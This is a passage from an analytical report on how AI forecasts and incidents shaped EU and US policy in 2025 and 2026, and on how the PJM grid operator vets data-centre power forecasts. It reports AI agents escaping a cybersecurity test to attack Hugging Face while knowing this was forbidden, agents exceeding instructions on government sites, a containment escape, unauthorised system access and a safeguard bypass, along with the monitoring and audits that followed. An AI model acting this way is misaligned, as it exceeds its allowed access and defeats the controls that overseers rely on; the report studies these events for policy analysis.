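On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, as MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They also wanted the Commission to check companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. The scientists came from computer science, cognitive science, psychology and other fields, and within a week more than 200 people had signed.

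The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* reproduces the main paragraphs. The signatories called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and argued that repeating them damaged Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge. They also worried that the Commission was repeating the claims of companies it has to regulate.

Critics of the claim named Amodei, Huang and Altman as von der Leyen's sources but left out Bengio, a university professor who doesn't run an AI company. The omission made their case look stronger than it was, although three of her four sources did have a large financial interest in the forecast.

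Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will approach human reasoning within a year. An executive who is raising money would announce this 90% of the time if it were true, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the announcement should raise the official's estimate only from 10% to 11%. An independent tester who would make the same announcement 60% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it weren't, should raise it to 40%. The 80% figure may be too high, since executives see new models before anyone else does, but the official can't tell how much too high without asking someone who has no financial interest in the answer.

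The signatories went further and called the claim "inaccurate", though nobody could have known that seven weeks before 2026 began. They also complained that the executives' statements lacked "formal proof", which no forecast can have.

The Commission did not retract the claim. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI for the following year. The Commission argued that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

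That denial is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen". One can defend it on a technicality, because von der Leyen had said "approach" and the spokesperson was talking about reaching human level. In effect, though, the Commission relabelled a predictive scenario as an explorative one once people objected. The explorative version was more defensible and would have served von der Leyen's purpose just as well.

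Another Commission speech about AI may also have been poorly sourced. The same month, Science|Business reported that the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appeared to have relied on a discredited study.

### An argument for a flexible budget

Von der Leyen used the claim to argue that the EU's next seven-year budget should be easier to change. She told the conference that the EU had allocated 90% of the current budget at the start, and that less than 4% was flexible. She reasoned that if expectations about AI could move by 24 years during one budget, the EU should not fix its spending so far ahead.

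This argument depends on the old forecast having failed, but it holds even if the new one fails too. Suppose the EU can fund one of two training programmes, the first suited to AI changing office work slowly and the second to AI changing it fast. The right programme brings a benefit of 15 and the wrong one brings 5. The EU can also wait until it knows which programme it needs, which reduces the benefit of the right one by 1, to 14. If *p* is the chance of fast change, the first programme brings 15 − 10*p* on average and the second brings 5 + 10*p*. Waiting is therefore the best choice whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%.

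So von der Leyen only needed her audience to be unsure. Someone 95% certain of fast change should have wanted to commit the money to the second programme right away rather than keep it flexible. She seems to have understood this, because she then said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

The claim was also a small part of her case for a more flexible budget. She had already described how the EU had to find money for the pandemic, floods in Italy, an earthquake in Croatia and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Anyone who had watched this happen could support a more flexible budget without having a view on AI. In July 2025, Zaharieva (2025) told a group of science academies, on von der Leyen's behalf, that three major reports were guiding the Commission's work on the next budget. Even if the budget proposal repeated the 2026 date,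 it would be hard to argue that the budget would have been less flexible without the claim.

### The investment plans and the AI Act

The claim is more likely to have affected the AI investment plans. In the Paris speech, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a scheme to raise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU was to add €50 billion. About €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models.

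Von der Leyen justified InvestAI mostly by competition with the United States and China and mentioned the forecast only in passing. Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) adds that the first EU money would come from existing programmes. heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported that in September she gave another reason, that Europe needed its own AI to be independent.

The European Commission did include a related expectation in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published on 9 April. It expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". A draft seen by the trade publication Capacity, and reported in *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, included gigafactories that could support such models. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed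 the letter, conclude that the Commission had built the executives' speculation into policy.

Shrishak and Birhane are right that the plan includes the expectation. The May speech can't have put it there, since the plan came out six weeks earlier, although the same executives may have influenced both. Shrishak and Birhane don't identify a project that the Commission would have dropped if it had expected AGI later. A government that wants to catch up with America and China has a reason to build data centres on almost any timeline.

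The pace of the work also suggests that the Commission did not act as if it believed the date, since computing centres that open after 2026 would do little to prepare the EU for something expected that year. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports that a year after the plan, the EU had 19 smaller "AI factories", but the gigafactories were still "coming soon".

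Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, similarly concluded that the EU as a whole was not adequately prepared for AGI. They found that it had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that its AI Office had started with €46 million, less than half of what Britain gave its AI safety institute.

Their report also shows that people can repeat a forecast without accepting its date. They quote von der Leyen's sentence on the first page of their argument, as a sign that senior politicians now take short timelines seriously. But after reviewing about 300 sources, they conclude that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Alexander's grants programme had supported one of the co-authors, Bengüsü Özcan, in her work on raising awareness of AGI in Brussels.

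The claim's influence on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, is even harder to find. In April, a month before the budget speech, the Commission had already signalled that it was open to amending the law, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*. Companies wanted changes for their own reasons. The heads of more than 40 European firms, including Siemens, had asked for a two-year delay to key obligations, and by November draft amendments would have postponed some fines until August 2027, according to an article carried by Youboox. President Trump was also threatening tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies. The Commission denied giving in to outside pressure and said it aimed to help European businesses, according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*.

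Someone who expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 would have had good reason to want the rules in force by then. A delay into 2027 fits the companies' interests much better than it fits the forecast. Those companies have also kept their access to the Commission. Euronews (2026) reported in June that the Commission had appointed the chairman of Siemens to advise it on getting industry to adopt AI faster, and that 41 members of the European Parliament wanted to see his declaration of interests.

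Events seem to have got the Commission's attention more easily than the forecast did. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission replied that its AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in AI safety. At the end of July it set up a further team of 38, which *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presents as a response to the growing risks.

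### Was 2026 right?

"Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score because all three words are ambiguous. A model can approach a standard while remaining far below it. "Human" could mean an average adult or the best mathematician alive, and "reasoning" includes both proving theorems and noticing that a customer has misunderstood the price.

The claim's vagueness matters more for AI than it would for a person, because AI's abilities are much more uneven than people's tend to be. Negele and colleagues call this a "jagged frontier". In 2025 the best models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet Anthropic's Claude could not reliably run a small vending machine business.

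AI's abilities were still uneven in late 2026, though at a much higher level. By then AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and settled other long-open problems in mathematics, yet it failed at many ordinary work tasks.

| What "approach human reasoning" might mean | Position by late 2026 | Verdict on "2026" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best school pupils at competition mathematics | Achieved in 2025 | A year too late |
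| Solve problems that had defeated the best experts | Achieved in mathematics, in some cases with a person's guidance | Right |
| Do ordinary professional work reliably | Achieved on some tasks, but not on many others | Right only if that counts as "approaching" |
| Match people at most economically useful cognitive work | Not achieved | Too early |

Von der Leyen could fairly cite the second row, and her critics the fourth. The signatories called AI hype "baseless", which is now hard to defend, at least for mathematics. Their complaint about her sources is much easier to defend, because what AI achieved in 2026 doesn't show that the Commission had good reasons for its claim in May 2025.

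On either of the first two readings, the 2050 date she abandoned was far too late, and the 2026 date she adopted was closer. Even on the strictest reading, 2026 will have been closer if AI meets that standard before 2038, the midpoint between the two dates, so the new forecast could be off by more than a decade and still be the better one. Most of the 2030 to 2040 window that Negele and colleagues gave falls before 2038.

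The executives' interests pushed their forecasts towards early dates, and progress then turned out to be fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, companies that needed money for data centres would probably have kept forecasting early dates, and the Commission would have repeated them to the people who write its budget.

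## The American policy changes of 2026: scenarios or incidents?

The European Commission repeated a forecast but did little that depended on its date. In contrast, the American government and the leading AI companies changed course several times in six months in 2026, but rarely gave forecasts as a reason. Scenarios of dangerous AI had circulated for years by then. Vice President Vance had read AI 2027 by May 2025, but the administration kept promoting the industry for about another year. If credible stories steer decisions, we need to know why these stories took so long to have an effect, or whether something else changed people's minds.

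### An order signed at the second attempt

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, Vance told a group of technology executives that attackers could use such models to cripple small banks, hospitals and water treatment plants faster than local governments could respond. This is an imagined future too, but it goes only a step or two beyond an ability that Anthropic had already demonstrated, and it doesn't involve superintelligence.

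The White House began to consider formally reviewing new models before release. The Week's *AI* puts Mythos first among three causes of this shift. The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned against dangerous AI for years, called Mythos "a wakeup call" and wrote that the dangers were no longer hypothetical. Even people who already believed the scenarios seem to have thought that an event would persuade officials better.

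Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licence requirement, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead.

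One source gave Frazier and Rozenshtein a blunter reason, that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. If the source was right, the scenarios had the opposite effect on the White House from the one their writers hoped for, because a mild security measure looked suspect once people associated it with the scenarios. Sacks had been hostile for some time. The law firm Jones Walker recalls that in October 2025 he called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

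The same firm argued, in an article republished on Mondaq as *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, that the administration's attitude had won out over the evidence of what Mythos could do. That claim soon looked too strong, because Trump signed the order on 2 June after all. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The notable difference is that the government now asked for a month of early access to advanced models instead of 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Companies want a shorter wait whatever they believe about the future, so company interests are the likeliest explanation for that change, but they don't explain why there was an order at all.

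*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) justifies the order by "new national security considerations" and America's "global AI dominance". It doesn't mention a specific model, incident or forecast, and it refers to "adversaries" without naming China. Most of it is about defending computer systems against attack. The part about AI companies is voluntary, and the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking skills to decide which ones that part covers. Because the test measures what a model can do now, officials don't need a view on when AGI will arrive.

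Ten days later the government was much harsher. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security, cites a report that the chief executive of Amazon had raised the alarm. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before, and years of warnings may have made officials nervous, but a reported security flaw is enough to worry officials even if they have never read a scenario.

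### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and that OpenAI took several more days to realise its own models were responsible. The agents knew they were not supposed to be on the internet, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

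On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the greater risk of developing and testing more capable models internally. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connect the slowdown to the July escape. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

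Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. This is some of the best evidence for the importance of incidents. Both companies expected AI to transform the world within a few years, and both had warned about it, but only the one with the notorious accident paused. (Anthropic later reported four cases of its own models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation.)

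A forecast did appear among OpenAI's reasons in September. In a policy statement, OpenAI cited a warning from its chief scientist, Pachocki, that the potential for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, called for "extreme caution". Pachocki also calls the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company published evidence of such acceleration at about the same time, so the warning partly described the present.

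But OpenAI had held this expectation since at least October 2025, when it made an automated researcher its goal. After the July attack, it treated much the same expectation as a reason to be careful. The attack seems to have changed how OpenAI thought it should respond to its forecast more than the forecast itself.

That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) that public attention to AI risk surged. Coxon's warning was a forecast, and resigning over it is self-binding in Beckert's sense. But the resignation came only weeks after the most alarming incident so far, so we can't tell from it how many people would have listened in a year without such incidents.

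OpenAI announced another pause in late September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, presented the two together, and most readers must have assumed that the agents' actions caused the pause. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's report instead connects the pause to a separate escape on 20 September. An incident was responsible either way, but a reader going by the timing alone could easily pick the wrong one.

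### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump was still dismissive in the last week of September, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. But on 29 September he hosted the heads of the leading AI companies, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*AISN #83* points out that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). He ordered federal agencies to do the same that day. The accord on "super intelligence" therefore covers the chatbots of 2026. Its title seems to borrow the central word of AI 2027, but it doesn't show that anyone in the White House expects machines to surpass people.

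*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this clause to accidents OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The match is specific enough to be convincing, since few people would have thought to ask a company for this promise two years earlier. Mascellino's account doesn't refer to any forecast.

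The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as self-regulation in response to a series of safety failures. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

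Dates came later, on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

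### The reasons people gave

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on AI security | New security risks from advanced AI; American dominance | Ability and competition |
| 12 June | Order to restrict two Anthropic models | A way around one model's safeguards | Discovered flaw |
| 18 August | OpenAI's first announced pause | Internal tests get riskier as models improve | Ability |
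| September | OpenAI's policy statement | Possible recursive self-improvement | Forecast |
| Late September | OpenAI's second pause | An escape on 20 September | Incident |
| 29 September | White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models that hack in unintended ways | Ability and incidents |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Incident |

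The only forecast in the table is undated and comes from a company that was trying to build what it forecast. The last column omits public pressure, although there was plenty of it. In May, more than 60 of Trump's own allies, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to make tests of advanced models mandatory.

The reasons officials give are incomplete evidence of why they acted. A president who thinks fears about AI are overblown won't cite a doomsday scenario even if it worried his staff. Some important documents are also secret. On 9 September, a group of advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not published its framework for reviewing models under the June order, so outsiders couldn't see what it was based on. The incidents also did not change everything the government endorsed. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact*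 (2026), which member states adopted in North Carolina on 2 September, opens with productivity and competitiveness.

A forecast can also matter as evidence in court. A warning that influenced no one when it was made could still cost a company money if it helps show that the harm was foreseeable. California alleges that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Basu mentions a report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

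### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

The day after the accord, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to automate the whole process of AI research, and that his guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028". In August, his median for automated coding, an easier milestone, had been November 2027.

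He made three points about the attack on Hugging Face. First, about a thousand agents had taken part, and a company with automated research would run swarms hundreds of times larger. Second, the agents knew they were going beyond their task and did it anyway, and he feared that people might not notice similar behaviour from more capable systems until it was too late. Third, the agents had apparently gone through some alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

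An attack by a thousand agents shows that they can cooperate against instructions, which supports the claim that automated research would be dangerous if it came. But none of this supports the 50% chance that agents will be able to do a scientist's job by 2028. That date came from his team's separate forecasting work.

A simple calculation shows how much the forecast adds. Suppose an attack like July's does damage of 1 and has a 20% chance of happening again next year, and that slowing AI research would prevent it but cause a loss of 5. A senator who expects AI to stay about as capable as it is now faces an expected loss of 0.2 from an attack, so she shouldn't support the slowdown. A second senator accepts a 50% chance of automated research and assumes that a swarm 300 times larger would then do 300 times the damage. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 300 with automated research plus 0.5 ×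 0.2 × 1 without it, or about 30, so she should support the slowdown. Both senators know the same facts about July, but they disagree because of the 50% and the 300, which come from a forecast that no incident has yet confirmed.

Kokotajlo's two recommendations differ in the same way. He asked for much more transparency, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. Anyone alarmed by the attack might ask for that. He also wanted the companies to use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research, for example 10% instead of about half. That would make a lot of sense if automated research is the main danger, but little sense as a response to one break-in.

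Such a fivefold cut would be large but temporary. If computing power for AI research otherwise grew about 3.2-fold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner gives for the computing power used to train the best models, it would return to its earlier level in about 17 months.

Darren Chua, who watched the hearing, suggested in a comment under the published testimony that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in liability. Kokotajlo thought that making companies pay for harm was necessary but not enough. Liability depends on victims being able to sue afterwards, so it suits someone who expects more accidents like July's but is not much use against the outcome Kokotajlo fears, which may leave no survivors.

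### Could incidents have done it alone?

The accord includes auditors and internal controls, which any worried official might ask for after a series of break-ins, but no limit on automated research and no agreement with China to slow down. By that measure, the best explanation for the government's decisions is the simple one, that it was responding to incidents. The timing also supports this explanation. AI 2027 had been available for a year before Mythos, and the Manhattan Project proposal for longer, but the executive order came eight weeks after Mythos and the accord eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

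Strategic and commercial interests explain the timing badly, because they hardly changed. The administration had wanted light rules and American dominance since January 2025. But they explain very well why the response was mild. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to the leaked prospectus that Basu describes, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Voluntary promises suited both companies better than a licence requirement, and they let Trump respond to the accidents without slowing AI development.

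Even so, the same incidents led Trump to reject a slowdown and Kokotajlo to demand one, so they can't fully explain what people decided. Trump also expected China to catch up if America hesitated. Nobody can know whether that would happen, and Beckert would call it a fictional expectation, like AI 2027. This expectation is difficult to separate from interest, since it supports what the administration and much of the industry wanted anyway. But it helps to explain why in May the president could see an entirely voluntary order as dangerous.

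The scenarios' influence is easier to see in the preparations made before the incidents. The accord calls for companies to monitor "alignment" during training, before a model has customers. Researchers had worked on that problem for years because they took seriously the possibility that AI would turn against its makers, and funders such as Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the field. When agents did ignore their instructions, companies had people who could look for the cause, and an outside group, METR, could investigate. Had the government never heard of alignment, it would probably still have demanded better security after July, but it might have treated the attack as an ordinary hack.

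Kokotajlo proposed his own test to the senators of whether the companies were serious about slowing down. If they were, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would slow. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

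## How AI forecasting differs from energy planning

A company that wants to run a large AI data centre has to ask an electricity utility for a connection, often years before it needs the power. The request turns an expectation about AI into a number of megawatts, and the utility has to decide how much of it to believe before building new lines. So an AI company has to convince the utility as well as investors, who are otherwise the main audience for its plans.

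Many of these requests come from the area served by PJM, which runs the grid across thirteen states and Washington, DC. In its January load forecast, PJM (2026) expected peak summer demand to grow by 66 gigawatts in ten years, to 222 gigawatts in 2036. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about ten gigawatts.

### From a connection request to a forecast

Utilities collect requests from data centres and tell PJM, which has no data-centre queue of its own, each September how much extra demand they expect. American Electric Power (AEP), a utility with customers in Ohio and several other states, counts a project only after the customer has signed a letter of agreement or an electricity contract, according to its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025). It made an exception for Ohio, where new rules had temporarily stopped customers from signing.

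PJM then reduces the submissions, as Mooney (2025) describes in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*. It labels a project "firm" if the customer has signed up for the electricity or made a construction commitment. It assumes that a data centre will use 70% of the capacity its owner asked for, unless the utility has data showing otherwise, and that reaching this level takes at least three years. It generally ignores non-firm projects until 2030 and counts half of their demand after that. It also removes anything its economic model already covers, such as a battery plant in northern Illinois.

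If a 1,000-megawatt data centre is due to open in 2030 and the project is firm, PJM adds 700 megawatts to its forecast, and the data centre reaches that level in 2033 at the earliest. If the project is non-firm, PJM adds at most 350 megawatts.

The total was still too large, so PJM compared it with national projections from consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte. PJM has about 40% of the country's data centres, and concluded that they could grow by up to about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. It scaled down the non-firm projects to fit that limit. Scaling them down corrects for plans that can't all come true, but the consultancies also had to guess how fast AI would grow, and PJM's limit is too high if they were too optimistic.

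### Ghost projects and deposits

Developers who are still looking for a site often send the same project to several utilities. The Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls these "ghost projects". One 1,000-megawatt data centre requested in three places looks like 3,000 megawatts of demand. PJM's standard reductions, which include halving the demand, bring the total down to 1,050 megawatts, but the one data centre that gets built will use 700. The same reductions would have given the correct figure if the developer had asked only two utilities.

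Other requests are speculative, because the developer has no customer or doesn't control the land yet. These requests are worth making as long as they cost little. For example, a developer might have four possible sites and plan to build on one. A place in the queue is worth $20 million at the site she eventually picks and nothing at the others, so each request is worth $5 million on average. A $1 million fee won't stop her from making all four. But if each request requires a contract that costs $20 million to leave, signing early has an expected loss of $15 million and an expected gain of only $5 million. She will wait until she has picked a site and sign one contract.

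In Beckert's terms, the utility makes self-binding compulsory for developers. It leaves them out of its forecast if they won't put money behind their own forecasts, whereas Aschenbrenner chose to bet on his.

The rule can also be too strict. AEP argued for counting some unsigned projects because customers in crowded areas can't get a contract until the grid has room for them, and planners don't make room for customers without contracts. AEP proposed to count only the unsigned customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and to count their demand at the minimum they would have to pay for.

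### What happened to AEP Ohio's 30 gigawatts

AEP's Ohio subsidiary stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because it could not keep up with the requests. By the summer of 2025, it had 50 customers asking for 30 gigawatts (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). In July 2025, the state's utility regulator ordered the company to introduce a special tariff for data centres (PUCO, 2025).

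The tariff applies to new data centres above 25 megawatts. Developers first pay for a study of what their connection would require. Those who go ahead sign a twelve-year contract, post collateral unless their credit is very good, and owe three years of payments if they leave early. They also pay for up to 85% of the capacity they reserved even if they use less, compared with 65% under the old terms, according to the law firm Vorys. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 may have to pay for 85.

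New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the results from a letter AEP Ohio sent to the regulator in February 2026. Developers paid for studies of 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites, so the widely reported fall from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 did happen. But it was only the first step, because they then signed contracts for just 5.6 gigawatts. (AEP's own slides from September 2025 put the original queue at 38 gigawatts, which would make the fall even steeper.)

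The study fee turned out to be weak evidence that a project was real. In September 2025, AEP reduced the 13.0 gigawatts to 85% and sent PJM a figure of 11.1 gigawatts. The same calculation with the contracts customers had signed five months later gives 4.8 gigawatts, less than half of AEP's figure. PJM accepted AEP's total for non-firm projects in November 2025, on the grounds that AEP had already cut its requests by more than half.

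It is less clear why so many projects disappeared. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association told Nick Evans, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, that the figures had been inflated from the beginning. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Both could be partly right. A project that moves to Indiana leaves Ohio's forecast but still needs electricity, so the missing gigawatts don't measure how much AI companies exaggerate. Measuring that would require finding out what the developers who withdrew built elsewhere.

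Opposition to the tariff doesn't show who was speculating either. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the settlement behind the tariff. These companies do build data centres, and they had an ordinary interest in cheaper terms.

AEP Ohio still has 17.9 gigawatts of demand under contract, while all its customers together have needed at most about 10.5 gigawatts in recent years. Customers signed for 12.2 gigawatts of the contracted demand before the tariff, and they keep their old terms for now, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page. More than two-thirds of the contracted demand has therefore not passed the new test.

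Under the contracts, a company that reserved too much power will owe most of the bill itself. This changes who pays if AI needs less power than planned, but it does not prove that AI will need that much.

### Paying for data centres that nobody has built

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year, and it buys enough to cover the demand it forecasts. A higher forecast therefore raises electricity bills even if the demand never arrives. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. In *Watchdog* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which represents companies that pay these bills, cites the monitor's earlier finding that forecasts of speculative data centres had raised auction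 prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres had raised them by 4%.

PJM's auction rules require it to buy capacity based on its forecast, and households and factories pay for that capacity whether or not they find the forecast credible. No such rule requires anyone to act on the published scenarios of AI progress.

PJM has begun to check its data-centre forecasts against meter readings. PJM (2026) published the first results in May, and Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, announced that PJM would repeat the check every year. PJM's figures for each part of the grid add up to a forecast of about 7.7 gigawatts for July 2025 and measured demand of about 8.2 gigawatts, so the forecast was about 5% too low. But PJM made it only half a year ahead, when most of the data centres that would run that summer must already have existed. The complaints about inflated forecasts concern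 data centres planned for 2028 and later.

The rules became stricter during 2026. PJM's January forecast counted only firm projects in the near term, which helped lower the figure for 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6%. Its board also wanted outside reviews and better checks for duplicate requests (Bobbio, 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*). State governments were to comment on the utilities' figures first. A consultancy, Charles River Associates, would then compare the figures with its own forecast, which would run to 2047 and include "explicit uncertainty quantification" (Stover and Patria, 2026). The firm planned to lead the work itself and bring in partners with first-hand knowledge of the industry (Charles River Associates, 2026).

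In September, twelve utilities presented their requests for the next forecast. By then, PJM was using new guidelines that give more weight to how likely a project is to go ahead, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

The utilities also lowered their forecasts of large new customers. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new supply to serve data centres, but analysts now think it may need as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The lower forecast immediately changed the spending plan because the size of the purchase depended on it.

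Others want PJM to go much further. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November the market monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They fear that customers will otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### The two practices side by side

| Question | Data-centre demand in PJM's area | AI progress |
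|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the forecast? | The grid operator, utilities and state regulators | Mostly AI companies, donors and the forecasters themselves |
| Is the model open? | Methods and totals are public, but customers' details are not | Independent groups often publish their models; companies rarely do |
| Who reviews it? | States, a hired consultancy, the market monitor and consumer advocates | Invited readers, rival forecasters and critics online |
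| How firmly does physics limit it? | Firmly for each site, but not for the number of sites | Firmly for computing power, but hardly at all for abilities |
| How soon do errors show? | Within a year for next summer, after a decade for 2036 | Within months for test scores, perhaps never for vague claims about AGI |
| Can a regulator refuse the spending? | Yes, for some of it | Generally not |
| Does the forecaster build what it forecasts? | Utilities build the lines but not the data centres | AI companies do, independent forecasters don't |

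Energy forecasts are easier to check than AI forecasts because everyone agrees on what a megawatt is. People can settle an argument about electricity demand with a meter, but no instrument measures whether a model "approaches human reasoning". Even so, energy planners don't always learn of their errors sooner. Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded AI 2027 within ten months, whereas the *World Energy Outlook* underestimated solar power for more than a decade.

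Göke and colleagues argue that engineering models leave less room for bias than economic ones because physical laws are unambiguous. A modeller can't assume a power plant more efficient than thermodynamics allows, whereas some economic modellers assume that public spending raises growth and others that it lowers growth or has no effect. AI forecasters can rely on physics in the same way when they estimate how many chips a gigawatt can run, but estimating what a model trained on those chips will be able to do is more like economic modelling.

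But thermodynamics doesn't determine how many data centres companies will want, so it could not have protected PJM from ghost projects. Physical limits are most useful for ruling out impossible totals, and they can't help a forecaster choose between two possible ones.

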